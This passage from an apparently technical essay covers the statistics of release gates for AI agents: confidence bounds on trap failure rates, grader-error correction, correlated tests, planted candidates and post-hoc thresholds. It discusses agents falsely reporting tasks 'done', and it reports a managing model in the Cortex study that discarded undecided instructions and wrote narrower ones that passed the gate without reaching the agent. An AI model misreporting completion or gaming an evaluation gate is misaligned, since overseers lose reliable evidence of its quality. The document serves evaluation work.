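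Evaluators can work around the shortage of data by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extrapolating. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested a common version of this method on the toxicity of language models' replies. The tail index, a number that is higher when extreme values are more common, rose from 0.69 to 0.97 when Zhou added noise to the inputs of one model. That pilot used 2,000 prompts per condition, so only the top 100 scores in each determined the estimate. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in every condition, so passing the test did not show that the estimates were reliable. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 top scores in each condition, or 31,400 prompts.

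Zhou also found that scores with a fixed maximum can distort the estimate. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and the worst replies clustered just below it. The tails looked heavy on this scale but proved light after a log-odds transformation, which removes the upper limit. The agent's completeness score also runs from 0 to 1, so the same could happen there.

### What a result proves about a candidate

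The candidate's own failure rate is uncertain too. Suppose the pass mark is exactly 5% and the agent fails by reporting "done" on *x* of 200 traps. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the true failure rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of *x* or fewer failures. The developer can be 95% confident that the candidate's true rate is no higher than this bound.

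With no failures in *n* traps, the bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. This gives 2.95% for 100 traps, 1.49% for 200, and just below 1% for 299. To claim a trap rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 traps with no failures, or 473 if it wants to allow one. The suite of 200 cannot support that claim even if the agent never fails. The number 299 also appears in the radiological table because both calculations use the probability that a 1% event never occurs in *n* attempts.

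For the 5% mark, four failures in 200 give an upper bound of 4.5%, which is low enough. If the true failure rate were 5%, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.6% of the time, while five or fewer would occur 6.2% of the time. The limit is therefore four, whereas a naive reading of "at most 5%" allows ten. The agent with nine failures passes the naive rule, but its bound is 7.7%, so an agent that fails one trap in 13 might produce the same result.

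The same calculation applies to the honest positives. To show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the agent must recognise 188 of the 200, so the 184 in the earlier example are too few. Requiring both results further lowers the chance of passing, as the next section explains.

### How often each rule passes an agent

A rule's operating characteristic is its chance of passing a system at each possible true rate. For 200 independent traps, it follows from the binomial distribution:

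| True trap rate | Naive rule (at most 10 failures) | Confidence rule (at most 4 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 99.7% | 62.9% |
| 3% | 96.0% | 28.1% |
| 5% | 58.3% | 2.6% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |

The naive rule reliably separates an agent with a true rate of 3% from one with a true rate of 10%, but it does little better than chance when the true rate is near the 5% mark. The confidence rule almost never passes an agent at or above 5%, but it also rejects 72% of agents with a true rate of 3%, even though they meet the requirement. Only an agent with a true rate of about 1% or lower is reasonably certain to pass. With a larger suite of about 650 traps, a confidence rule for the same 5% mark would pass a 3% agent roughly 80% of the time.

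Which rule is better depends on the costs of the two errors. Using the figures from the previous section's cost rule, a 3% agent gains the developer $3,306 a day, and an 8% agent loses it $4,684. If half the candidates were of each kind, the naive rule would gain an average of $1,425 a day per candidate, and the confidence rule only $464, because it rejects most of the good agents. The confidence rule would do better only if an 8% agent did more than about $32,600 of damage a day. An agent that can delete a customer's records could easily do that much damage, but one that files routine reports probably wouldn't.

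The developer can pass agents with up to four failures, reject those with 16 or more, and hold the rest, including the agent with nine failures, for further testing. Sixteen or more failures are strong evidence that the true rate exceeds 5%, since an agent with a true rate of 5% would fail that many times only 4.4% of the time. These limits all assume that the developer fixed the rule in advance. If it searches over several thresholds or keeps adding traps until the agent passes, it needs the wider bounds that a later section covers.

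### Near-duplicate traps and repeated runs

The table assumes that each trap provides independent evidence, which is often untrue. *BioFirewall*'s screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an exact bound of 1.03%. However, 280 of the plans were copies of one template with different gene names, and the other eight came from two more templates. If only the three templates count as independent, the bound for 0 of 3 is 63.2%. *BioFirewall* reports both figures and claims no guarantee for real use.

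Suppose the developer built its 200 traps from 40 templates, with five variants of each, and an agent either falls for all five variants or for none. The suite then provides only 40 independent results. The naive rule allows two failed templates, so an agent with a true failure rate of 8% passes 37% of the time instead of 6.9%. The confidence rule allows no failed templates, yet an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes 13% of the time, above the rule's intended limit of 5%. Even a perfect result would be insufficient, because 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% requires 59 independent successes without a failure.

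Items in most suites are related to some degree without being exact copies. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related items instead of single items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one for comparisons between reviews of the same scientific papers. It resamples the 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's comparisons together, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The developer could resample its 40 templates in the same way.

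Repeated runs raise a similar question, because an agent may fall for a trap on one run and avoid it on the next. If the developer runs all 200 traps five times, it has 1,000 results, but how much the extra results add depends on whether the same traps cause the failures each time. An agent with a trap rate of 5% might fail the same ten traps on every run, in which case the standard error stays at 1.5 points. If every trap instead has the same 5% chance of fooling the agent on each run, the 1,000 results are as informative as 1,000 traps, and the standard error falls to 0.7 points. To find out which case is closer, the developer has to compare each trap's results across runs. A single run isn't enough even at a fixed sampling temperature, which *BioFirewall* notes doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable.

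The developer must also decide how to count repeated runs. The average over five runs estimates the same trap rate as a single run, but counting a trap as failed if the agent falls for it in any of the five runs measures a different rate. Under the second rule, an agent that falls for each trap 2% of the time, independently on each run, would score 9.6% and miss a threshold that it meets comfortably on a single run.

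### Errors by the grader

In the running example, software reads the agent's reported status, so grading errors should be rare. If the agent wrote its report as ordinary prose, a language model might have to judge whether each report claimed completion. Suppose that this grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the good answers, and that the agent's true trap rate is 2%. On average, 4 of the 200 answers are failures, of which the grader flags 3.6. It also flags 5.9 of the 196 good answers. The observed rate is 9.5 ÷ 200, or 4.7%. With *c* for the share of failures that the grader catches and *f* for the share of good answers that it flags, the general formula is:

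observed rate = *f* + (*c* − *f*) × true rate

Most of the flags are wrong here because good answers greatly outnumber failures. The agent's chance of passing the naive rule falls from 99.7% to 65%. Grading errors can also help a bad agent. A grader that caught only half the failures and never flagged a good answer would make a true failure rate of 8% look like 4%.

If the developer knows *c* and *f*, it can reverse the formula:

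true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

For the example, this is 0.0174 ÷ 0.87, which recovers the 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. The developer also has to estimate *c* and *f* from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked, and the confidence interval has to include the error in those estimates. In one of the paper's examples, the grader recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited test items.

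For a gate, the developer can correct the pass mark instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the tolerated true failure rate into an observed rate, then subtracts a margin for error in both the test and the calibration set. A true rate of 5% corresponds to an observed 7.35%. If the calibration set contains 100 failures and 100 good answers labelled by people, the margin is 4.0 points, which leaves a pass mark of 3.3%, or at most six flags in 200. But a perfect agent would receive six wrong flags on average, so it would pass only 61% of the time.

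Even grading 10,000 traps would leave a margin of 2.7 points, mostly because of the uncertainty in *f*, so the developer should have people label more good answers. With 1,000 of them, the limit for the suite of 200 rises to eight flags, and a perfect agent passes 85% of the time.

### When the grader correction fails

The correction can produce impossible results. In the example, any observed rate below 3% gives a negative trap rate. An observed rate that low can easily occur by chance, and it doesn't prove that the agent never fails. The study of AI reviewers has the same problem when the observed rate is below 3.2%, and it sets the corrected rate to zero in those cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, one of the grader's error rates for a film dataset was based on only three labelled items. Three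 of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

No formula can correct a grader's result if that result is unrelated to the failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A language model also scored the conversations, and in a later set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. These notes didn't affect the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The gate's zero therefore contained no information about quality that a correction could recover. The remedy was to connect the gate to the scores and give the grader suitable categories.

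The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the candidate's answers as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it can fail badly otherwise. The divisor *c* − *f* is the grader's Youden's J, so a low J magnifies every error in the calibration. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison that used the same calibration for two models, the corrected result favoured the worse one with high confidence. A developer that measured its grader on the previous version of the agent should therefore label some of the new version's answers before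 relying on the old figures.

Graders differ a great deal in accuracy, and a poor grader's replies can still look sound. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, had two language models score whether retrieved documents supported each of 1,200 answers. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a supported answer gets a higher score than an unsupported one, where guessing would give 0.5. The cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, reached only 0.603, although all its replies were correctly formatted and gave plausible explanations. GPT-4o reached 0.783, but its results ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. Both models are older, so the exact values may not apply to current graders. The reference labels also came from other language models, which the benchmark's creators had calibrated against people. Still, the variation across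 subjects is a good reason for developers to test a grader on their own material.

### Comparing two versions

A no-regression rule has a further source of error, because the pass rates of both the current version and the candidate are uncertain. Zeloni and colleagues simulated this with a baseline system that passed 80% to 90% of items, depending on the category, and a candidate that was five points worse, equally good or five points better. A naive gate promoted the candidate if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the baseline's. The AGO gate instead calculated the probability that the candidate was more than three points worse. It sent the candidate to human review if that probability was at least 40%, and blocked it if the probability was 80% or more.

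With 20 to 200 items per version and 1,000 simulations for each setting, the naive gate promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of the worse candidates. The AGO gate promoted 22.2% to 35.1%, so even with 200 items it promoted more than one in five. The worse candidate is only two points beyond the permitted margin, while the standard error of the difference between two 200-item runs is about 3.6 points.

But the AGO gate also blocked 23.8% to 48.6% of unchanged candidates or sent them to review, and it promoted slightly fewer of the better candidates than the naive gate did. With the review threshold at 50% instead of 40%, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, which is no better than the naive gate. So the benefit came from the stricter threshold, not from calculating a probability alone. A naive gate with a margin smaller than three points would also have promoted fewer of the worse candidates,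 but Zeloni and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The simulation treats the two runs as independent. A developer that gives both versions the same traps can get stronger evidence by comparing the results trap by trap, since a trap that both versions fail, or both pass, doesn't show which one is worse. If the old agent fails 12 traps and the new one fails the same 12 plus six others, only those six are evidence of a regression. If the versions were equally good, all six differences would go against the new one only once in 64 times. This result is therefore fairly strong evidence of a regression, although 12 and 18 failures in two independent runs would not be.

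## Combining criteria, and testing the gate itself

Most gates check several things, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. The reporting agent has to meet both of its conditions, the 5% on traps and the 90% on honest positives. This is a pass-all rule, so a candidate that fails either condition fails the gate. An *r*-of-*k* rule requires only *r* passes out of *k* tests, and a rule with a hold band adds a third outcome between pass and fail.

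### Which failures a gate can forgive

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when a candidate must pass every check, adding a second check cannot raise the rate of false clearances, however poor that check is, because every candidate still has to pass the first one. A developer can therefore add a language model as a second judge beside a fixed test without weakening the gate. If passing either check were enough, the model could let through work that the fixed test rejects. For this reason, their software only allows checks to be combined by requiring a pass on all of them.

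The confidence rule also rejects more agents that should pass. An agent with a true trap rate of 1% has a 94.8% chance of meeting the rule's limit of four failures in 200 traps. If its true honest-positive rate is 95%, it has an 80% chance of recognising at least 188 honest positives, the number required at the same level of confidence. The traps and the honest positives are separate items, so the two chances multiply, and the agent passes the whole gate only 76% of the time.

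An r-of-k rule requires an agent to pass only r of the k criteria, so it rejects fewer good agents than a rule that requires all of them. Suppose the developer has 12 sets of traps, each from a different kind of task and each with its own pass mark. A good agent fails any one set 5% of the time, a bad agent passes any one set 30% of the time, and the results are independent. If the agent must pass all 12 sets, a good agent succeeds 54% of the time. If 11 are enough, a good agent succeeds 88% of the time, and a bad agent still passes only about once in 65,000 attempts.

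Forgiving a failure is reasonable here because all 12 sets measure the same requirement and a good agent will sometimes fail one by bad luck, but not when each test covers a different requirement. If the developer also required that the agent never delete files outside its workspace, a two-out-of-three rule would pass an agent that deletes customers' files if it did well on traps and honest positives. A weighted average and Youden's J have the same fault. Pollanen therefore limits r-of-k rules to tests that are noisy measures of one criterion, and puts every mandatory requirement in a separate pass-all check. A gate can use both, applying an r-of-k rule to the tests within each requirement and a pass-all rule across the requirements.

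### Promote, hold or roll back

A hold band is for results that don't settle the question. In the running example, agents with 5 to 15 failures on the traps fall in this band and go on to further testing.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a three-way rule for a marketing-analytics assistant. The gate promotes a build if it meets all five targets, which include passing 95% of the safety tests and citing sources in 80% of the answers that need them. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate rolls the build back. Otherwise, it holds the build for engineers to decide.

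In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rolled-back builds cited sources in 50% of the relevant answers, below the threshold of 56%. Without the citation check, the gate would have promoted both, while dropping the safety measure would have changed no decision. The study therefore provides some evidence for the citation check, but very little about the other limits and none about the hold band.

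Setting the lower line at 70% of the target is also questionable. For the safety target of 95%, the line is 66.5%, so the gate would hold, rather than roll back, a build that failed a third of its safety tests. The formula makes no sense for measures where lower is better. Maiorano's illustrative pseudocode applies it to response time, with a target of 15 seconds, and would roll back any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds. The working gate must use different code, because it promoted a build that answered in 8.0 seconds. A developer can avoid both problems by basing the band on sampling error, as in the running example, or on the harm at each end of the band.

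A hold also needs somebody to resolve it. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested a tool that decides whether to add a written instruction to a coding agent's configuration. The tool runs the agent on a set of tasks with and without the new instruction, and a script then applies a pass-all rule. It keeps the instruction only if all of these hold:

- At least one task improved.
- The agent passed at least two more runs in total with the instruction than without it.
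- No task lost more than one of its three runs.
- No task that the agent had always passed lost any run.
- The agent actually used the instruction at least once.

If only the third or fourth condition fails, the tool repeats the affected tasks before rejecting the instruction. If the data are faulty, or no task had room to improve, the tool gives no verdict and reports that a new run is needed.

In four trials of the whole process, the script kept 18 instructions, rejected five and gave no verdict on three. The language model that managed the process discarded those three instead of repeating the runs. One of them, about handling amounts of money, had won five runs and lost none, but in seven attempts the tool could not determine whether the agent had received it. The model then wrote narrower versions that applied to only five files. These passed the gate, but the agent never received them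 in 30 later attempts at new money tasks. The agent's pass rate on those tasks stayed at 26.7%. In the other three trials, a broader instruction reached the agent in at least 28 of the 30 attempts.

### How many cleared systems are good

A gate with low error rates can still pass mostly bad systems if good ones are rare. Suppose every good candidate has a true trap rate of 3% and every bad one 8%. The naive rule (at most ten failures in 200) passes 96.0% of the good candidates and 6.9% of the bad ones. If half the candidates are good, 93% of the agents it passes are good. If only one in ten is good, that share drops to 61%. The confidence rule passes only 28.1% of the good candidates, but it passes so few bad ones that 99% of the agents it passes are good, even when only one in ten candidates is.

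Pollanen calls this share deployment precision. It depends on three quantities:

- σ, the sensitivity, is the share of acceptable candidates that the gate passes.
- *q*, the false-clearance rate, is the share of unacceptable candidates that it passes.
- Ω is the number of unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one.

precision = 1 ÷ (1 + Ω × *q* ÷ σ)

To reach a target precision τ, the gate must therefore satisfy

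*q* ÷ σ ≤ (1 − τ) ÷ (τ × Ω)

If the pool has 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and 99% of those that pass should be acceptable, the gate must pass unacceptable candidates at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it passes acceptable ones. The formula applies to a candidate drawn from the pool before testing, not to one the developer picks from the cleared systems afterwards.

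### Tests that make the same mistakes

Pollanen uses this formula to ask how many of *k* tests a model should have to pass. The miss rate *p* is the probability that an unacceptable model passes a given test, and the false-alarm rate η is the probability that an acceptable model fails it. In the main example, *p* is 30%, η is 5%, and the pool contains 1,000 unacceptable models and ten acceptable ones.

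If the tests are independent, an unacceptable model passes eight tests with probability 0.3<sup>8</sup>, or 0.0066%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%. The ratio of the first probability to the second is just below the required one ten-thousandth, so eight tests are enough for a precision of 99%, while seven would give 97%.

Real tests tend to make the same mistakes, because a flaw that one benchmark misses is likely to escape similar ones. Pollanen models this with a hidden value θ for each model. For an unacceptable model, θ measures how well its flaw escapes the whole suite. For an acceptable one, it measures how clearly the suite recognises its quality. On each test, the model gets a score of

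*S* = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where θ and ε both follow the standard normal distribution and ε is new for every test. The model passes if *S* exceeds a cutoff *c*, which takes one value for acceptable models and another for unacceptable ones, so that the error rates on each single test stay at η and *p*. The latent correlation ρ is the share of a score's variance that comes from the common θ.

For a fixed θ the tests are independent, and the model passes each one with probability Φ((√ρ × θ − *c*) ÷ √(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The number of passes is then binomial. Averaging over all values of θ gives the gate's σ and *q*.

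The effect is largest for models with well-hidden flaws. At a correlation of 0.5, an unacceptable model whose θ is two standard deviations above average passes each test 90% of the time, so it passes all eight about 42% of the time. About 2% of unacceptable models have a θ that high, or around 23 in a pool of 1,000.

The table shows how many tests a pass-all gate needs for a precision of 99%, and what share of the acceptable models it then keeps:

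| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

Pollanen proves that, under this statistical model, a large enough pass-all suite reaches any precision below 100%, but the share of acceptable models that pass tends to zero as the suite grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the gate with 5,182 tests rejects more than nine in ten acceptable models.

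Precision also rises with every additional pass the gate requires, so a developer that looks only at precision will always choose pass-all, however many good models that rejects. Pollanen instead chooses the most lenient gate that meets the precision target, since every stricter one keeps fewer good models. With 20 independent tests, this means requiring 15 passes, which gives a precision of 99.6% and keeps almost every acceptable model, while requiring all 20 would keep only 36% of them.

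Correlation removes most of this freedom. At a correlation of 0.1, the gate must require 19 of 20 passes, and it keeps 74% of the acceptable models. At 0.3, no gate meets the target, because even requiring 20 of 20 gives a precision of only 85.6%. A larger suite helps when the correlation is low. At 0.1, requiring 64 of 80 passes is enough and keeps 99% of the acceptable models. At 0.3, a model has to pass all 80, and the gate keeps 28% of the acceptable models.

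Pollanen calculated all of these numbers from assumed values and did not measure any real release process. The calculations also assume that every test has the same error rates and that there is only one shared cause of error, although real suites may have several. Correlation doesn't always make tests less useful. Two tests could each be no better than a coin flip alone, but if they always agree on good models and always disagree on bad ones, together they would separate the two groups perfectly.

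### A release decision for 500 checkpoints

Pollanen also works through a decision for a team with 500 checkpoints, of which about ten are acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before. It assumes a latent correlation of 0.2 but has never measured it. The table compares that assumption with a true correlation of 0.4:

| Passes required | Good kept, of 10 (at 0.2) | Bad released (at 0.2) | Precision (at 0.2) | Good kept, of 10 (at 0.4) | Bad released (at 0.4) | Precision (at 0.4) |
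|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 0.569 | 9.3 | 25.7 | 0.265 |
| 11 of 12 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 0.792 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 0.402 |
| 12 of 12 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.937 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.616 |

Even under the team's own assumption, no gate reaches 99%. If the team releases checkpoints under the pass-all rule anyway, it accepts a lower standard, and Pollanen argues that it should do so explicitly.

If the true correlation is 0.4, the precision of the pass-all gate is 0.616 instead of 0.937. The gate passes slightly more good checkpoints than the team expected, but also 4.3 bad ones instead of 0.4. This 0.32 drop in precision is about twice the 0.15 drop from requiring 11 passes instead of 12, so the unmeasured correlation matters more than the number of required passes, which the team would probably spend its time on. The correlation has an even larger effect on the size of the suite. A pass-all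 gate needs 22 tests to reach 99% precision at a correlation of 0.2, and 216 at 0.4.

A team has to measure the correlation between tests' errors among models it already knows to be unacceptable, and separately among acceptable ones. A leaderboard mixes the two groups. Good models tend to pass most tests and bad ones tend to fail them, so the results correlate even if the tests' errors are independent. The correlation of pass-or-fail results also understates the latent correlation. For tests that half the models pass, a latent correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.33.

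### Submitting candidates of known quality

Measuring the miss rate and the false-alarm rate also requires candidates whose quality the developer knows from something other than their scores. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs, but those later decisions came from the same gate. When two people judged 60 of the assistant's answers without seeing the automated verdicts, their judgments matched the verdicts 67% and 63% of the time, which is little or no better than chance for this mix of answers. Some of the disagreement was harmless, since 16 of the 20 automated rejections were for slow responses, which a reader can't see in the text. But a language model acting as judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

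A developer can get more direct evidence by submitting three kinds of candidates to the gate:

- **Placebos** are changes that should have no effect. For the reporting agent, this could be the current version under a new name.
- **Harmful changes** make the system worse in a known way, such as an instruction to report "done" as soon as any test passes.
- **Known improvements** fix a fault that the developer has confirmed independently.

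A no-regression gate should pass a placebo, so every placebo it rejects is a false rejection, but a gate that admits only improvements should reject placebos.

Giampieri ran this kind of test on Cortex with 29 candidate instructions. The project had conventions that the agent often broke, such as adding every visible change to a changelog. Twenty of the instructions were placebos that gave plausible advice about unrelated matters, five were harmful ones that contradicted a convention, and four were good ones that explained the conventions correctly. Giampieri set three criteria for success before the test. The gate had to reject all five harmful instructions, keep at least three of the four good ones, and keep so few placebos that the upper confidence bound on the share kept was below 25%.

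| Candidates | Kept | Rejected or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 placebos | 0 | 12 rejected, 8 without a verdict |
| 5 harmful | 0 | 2 rejected, 3 without a verdict |
| 4 good | 2 | 2 not kept |

The gate met only the first criterion, since the upper bound for placebos was 17%. Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the agent never opened any of the placebos. Each was a "skill", which the agent sees as a one-line description and can choose to read. The script rejected 12 of them for never being used and had no basis for a verdict on the other eight. Seven of the 20 seemed to improve the results in the first round of runs, but the agent had not read them, so those gains were chance. The requirement that the agent use an instruction stopped these placebos, so the test doesn't show whether the other conditions would stop a useless instruction that the agent does read.

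The harmful candidates didn't test the gate's ability to detect harm. Two were skills that the agent never opened. The other three were "rules", which load automatically, so they did reach the agent. But the first round of runs looks for improvement, so it uses only tasks that the agent has been failing, and an instruction can't break a task that already fails. One round did include a task that the agent passed without the instruction, and the harmful rule made the agent fail it. The script still gave no verdict, because it first checks whether any task has room to improve, and none did. A test of harm would need to run these instructions on tasks that the agent normally passes, and the gate would have to check for damage before looking for gains.

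The two good instructions that the gate didn't keep were also skills that the agent never opened, and it is doubtful that they should be labelled good. In a separate experiment, the agent saw each skill's description in 90 attempts at new tasks but never opened either skill. Its pass rates on the two conventions the skills explained were about the same as without them. The advice was correct but had no effect in that form, so the gate may have been right not to keep it.

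The instructions that Cortex kept in the four trials still raised the agent's pass rate on new tasks about the conventions from 21.5% to 76.5%. That comparison measures the whole process of finding, writing and selecting instructions. To isolate the gate's contribution, Giampieri also tested a configuration that included the rejected instructions. But the trial used for this test had discarded only one instruction, and the managing model had discarded it without a verdict from the gate, so the result was inconclusive.

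### Comparing a gate with random admission

A gate that rejects almost every candidate will reject most of the bad ones, even if it chooses at random. For a random gate, *q* and σ are equal, so by Pollanen's formula the share of good systems among those it clears is the same as in the pool. A useful gate has to do better than a random one that passes the same number of candidates.

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, makes this comparison for trading strategies. Researchers who test many strategies on past prices and adopt the best one often pick a strategy that was merely lucky. In real data nobody knows which strategies have a true advantage, so Zheng created 40 artificial ones and gave five of them a small constant extra return. The experiment compared three ways of choosing:

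1. **Search alone** adopts the strategy with the best past return for its risk.
2. **The gate** adopts the best strategy that passes four statistical criteria, or none if all fail.
3. **Random admission** takes the choice of the search, but adopts it only with a fixed probability, which Zheng set to match the gate's rate of adoption.

Zheng repeated this 400 times for each strength of the true advantage. The strength is a *t*-statistic, which compares the extra return with the noise in the data:

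| Strength (*t*) | Search alone: false choices | Gate: runs with an adoption | Gate: false adoptions | Random admission: false adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59.0% | 1.7% | 40.0% | 100% |
| 1.44 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 2.87 | 1.0% | 60.3% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence for the gate, which made about 19 adoptions, none false. A random selection of that size from the search's choices would include no false adoptions only about once in 200 times. Zheng found a similar pattern with simulated strategies built on the returns of real Chinese funds. When the true advantage was strong, the search was almost always right, and the gate's main effect was to reject good strategies.

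The first row shows the largest difference but is much weaker evidence. The gate made only about seven adoptions there, and 40% were false, so Zheng's statement that the gate reduces false discoveries to zero for weak signals doesn't hold for this setting. The 100% for random admission is also due to chance in a small sample. Random admission takes its choices from the search, so over many runs its share of false adoptions must approach the search's 59%.

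The control is easy to get wrong. Zheng's first version removed strategies below a quantile cutoff and took the best of the rest, so it always chose the same strategy as the search. The second took the best of a random subset, so it always adopted something and could not match the gate's low adoption rate. A working control must be able to adopt nothing, at a rate the researcher can adjust.

Planting real advantages also exposed a fault in an early version of the gate, which rejected every strategy, even genuine ones with a *t* of 4.0. The criteria used total returns, and market-wide movements hid the differences between strategies. One of the four criteria rejected every genuine strategy at every strength. After Zheng measured returns relative to the market, the gate adopted a genuine strategy with a *t* of 4.0 in 98.3% of runs. Without the planted strategies, a researcher would probably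 have blamed the candidates rather than the gate. Zheng recommends reporting how often each criterion rejects genuine and worthless candidates, which would reveal a broken criterion in any pass-all gate. The same breakdown can show that a criterion adds nothing. Removing Zheng's minimum sample size changed none of the results on the artificial strategies.

### Are planted candidates too easy to catch?

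The main objection to these tests is that planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones. People who know how the gate works tend to plant faults that it was built to catch, while real faults are often subtle or appear in combinations that nobody thought of. For example, Zheng's planted strategies have a constant advantage, but the advantage of real strategies fades over time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work to test the automatic checks in a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, and found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. When the researchers tried a new kind of damage without changing the checks again, the checks accepted 14 of 60 pieces (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The earlier zero was misleading because it showed only that the checks could catch the faults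 that had guided their repair.

The objection therefore applies only to good results. A gate that passes an obvious fault is flawed even if real faults are harder to find, and both the 47 defects and Zheng's gate that rejected everything were found this way. Developers usually have no reliable labels for ordinary candidates, so an imperfect estimate of the error rates is often the only one available.

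The developer can also make the planted candidates harder to catch. It can use old versions of the agent that caused real incidents, ask people who haven't seen the gate to create the faults, and hold back one kind of fault until the repairs are finished. It can vary the size of a fault, as Zheng varied the strength of the advantage. If the gate reliably rejects agents that misreport 15% of the traps but clears half of those that misreport 6%, the developer knows roughly which faults the gate will miss.

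The labels need checking as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues first counted 21 accepted faults in 67 attempts, but on review they found that seven of the 21 were mislabelled, some because the damage had removed what the task prohibited. The gate also needs to be tested on enough harmful candidates. If it rejects all five in a test, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of similar candidates it would clear is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 rejections without a miss, the same number as for independent traps.

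## What makes a threshold post hoc, and why it misleads

The error rates in the last two sections hold only if the developer fixes the rule before seeing the results. Suppose the agent reports "done" on 12 of the 200 traps, a trap rate of 6%, and fails the 5% mark. The team then decides that 5% was unrealistic for tasks this hard and raises the mark to 7%. The agent now passes, although nobody has retrained it.

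The 7% is a post-hoc threshold, meaning that someone chose or changed it knowing the results it applies to. The team's reasons don't affect the definition. The team may sincerely believe that 7% is the better number, and it may be right.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why good faith doesn't help. They write *T*(*y*; φ) for a test result that depends on the data *y* and on the analyst's choices φ, such as which items to exclude. The usual error rates apply if the analyst fixes φ in advance. If the analyst chooses φ after seeing the data, the result is *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), and those error rates fail because different data would have led to a different, equally sensible-looking choice. This can happen even when the analyst runs only one analysis, and researchers who know they never searched for a favourable result tend to assume, wrongly, that it doesn't affect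 them.

In the example, *y* is the list of traps the agent failed and φ is the pass mark. The team tried only one new mark. But if the agent had failed 15 traps, the team might have settled on 8% instead, and if it had failed nine, the team would not have discussed changing the mark.

A report can state a threshold without having set it in advance. In *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, a review of the literature on medical tests, Arredondo Montero (2025) found that researchers often derive a cutoff and evaluate it on the same patients. Reviewers who grade such studies for bias then assume the threshold was prespecified because the study states one. Readers could make the same mistake with a release report that gives a trap rate of 6% against a limit of 7%. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, warns of the equivalent problem in AI gates, where adjusting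 thresholds to match observed outcomes makes the evaluation circular.

### Other ways of using results

Developers constantly make decisions based on results, and most of these decisions don't create a post-hoc threshold.

Tuning an agent on a development set, where the team sees the results as it works, changes the agent but not the pass threshold. If the agent overlooks missing database indexes and the developer adds an instruction to check for them, the agent may really improve. Its score on the development items will probably exaggerate the improvement, but the team can still judge it fairly by applying the same threshold to new items.

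Overfitting to a reused test also leaves the mark where it was, but it makes the result too good. The team runs version after version on the same 200 traps and keeps the changes that lower the trap rate, so the agent gradually becomes suited to those particular traps. This can happen even if the mark has been 5% for years.

A developer can legitimately choose a cutoff on development data and then test it on fresh data. For example, the developer can try every cutoff for the completeness score on the development set, settle on 0.83, and measure both rates at 0.83 on a confirmation set whose results nobody has seen. The cutoff is post hoc for the development set but prespecified for the confirmation set, so a threshold is post hoc only in relation to particular results. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for hypotheses, which researchers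 generate from existing observations and test on new ones.

### Why the pass carries no information

The argument against post-hoc marks is short:

1. A pass is evidence that a system is good only if a bad system would probably have failed.
2. If the developer puts the mark wherever the observed result requires, every system passes, whatever its quality.
3. A pass of this kind is therefore no evidence of quality.

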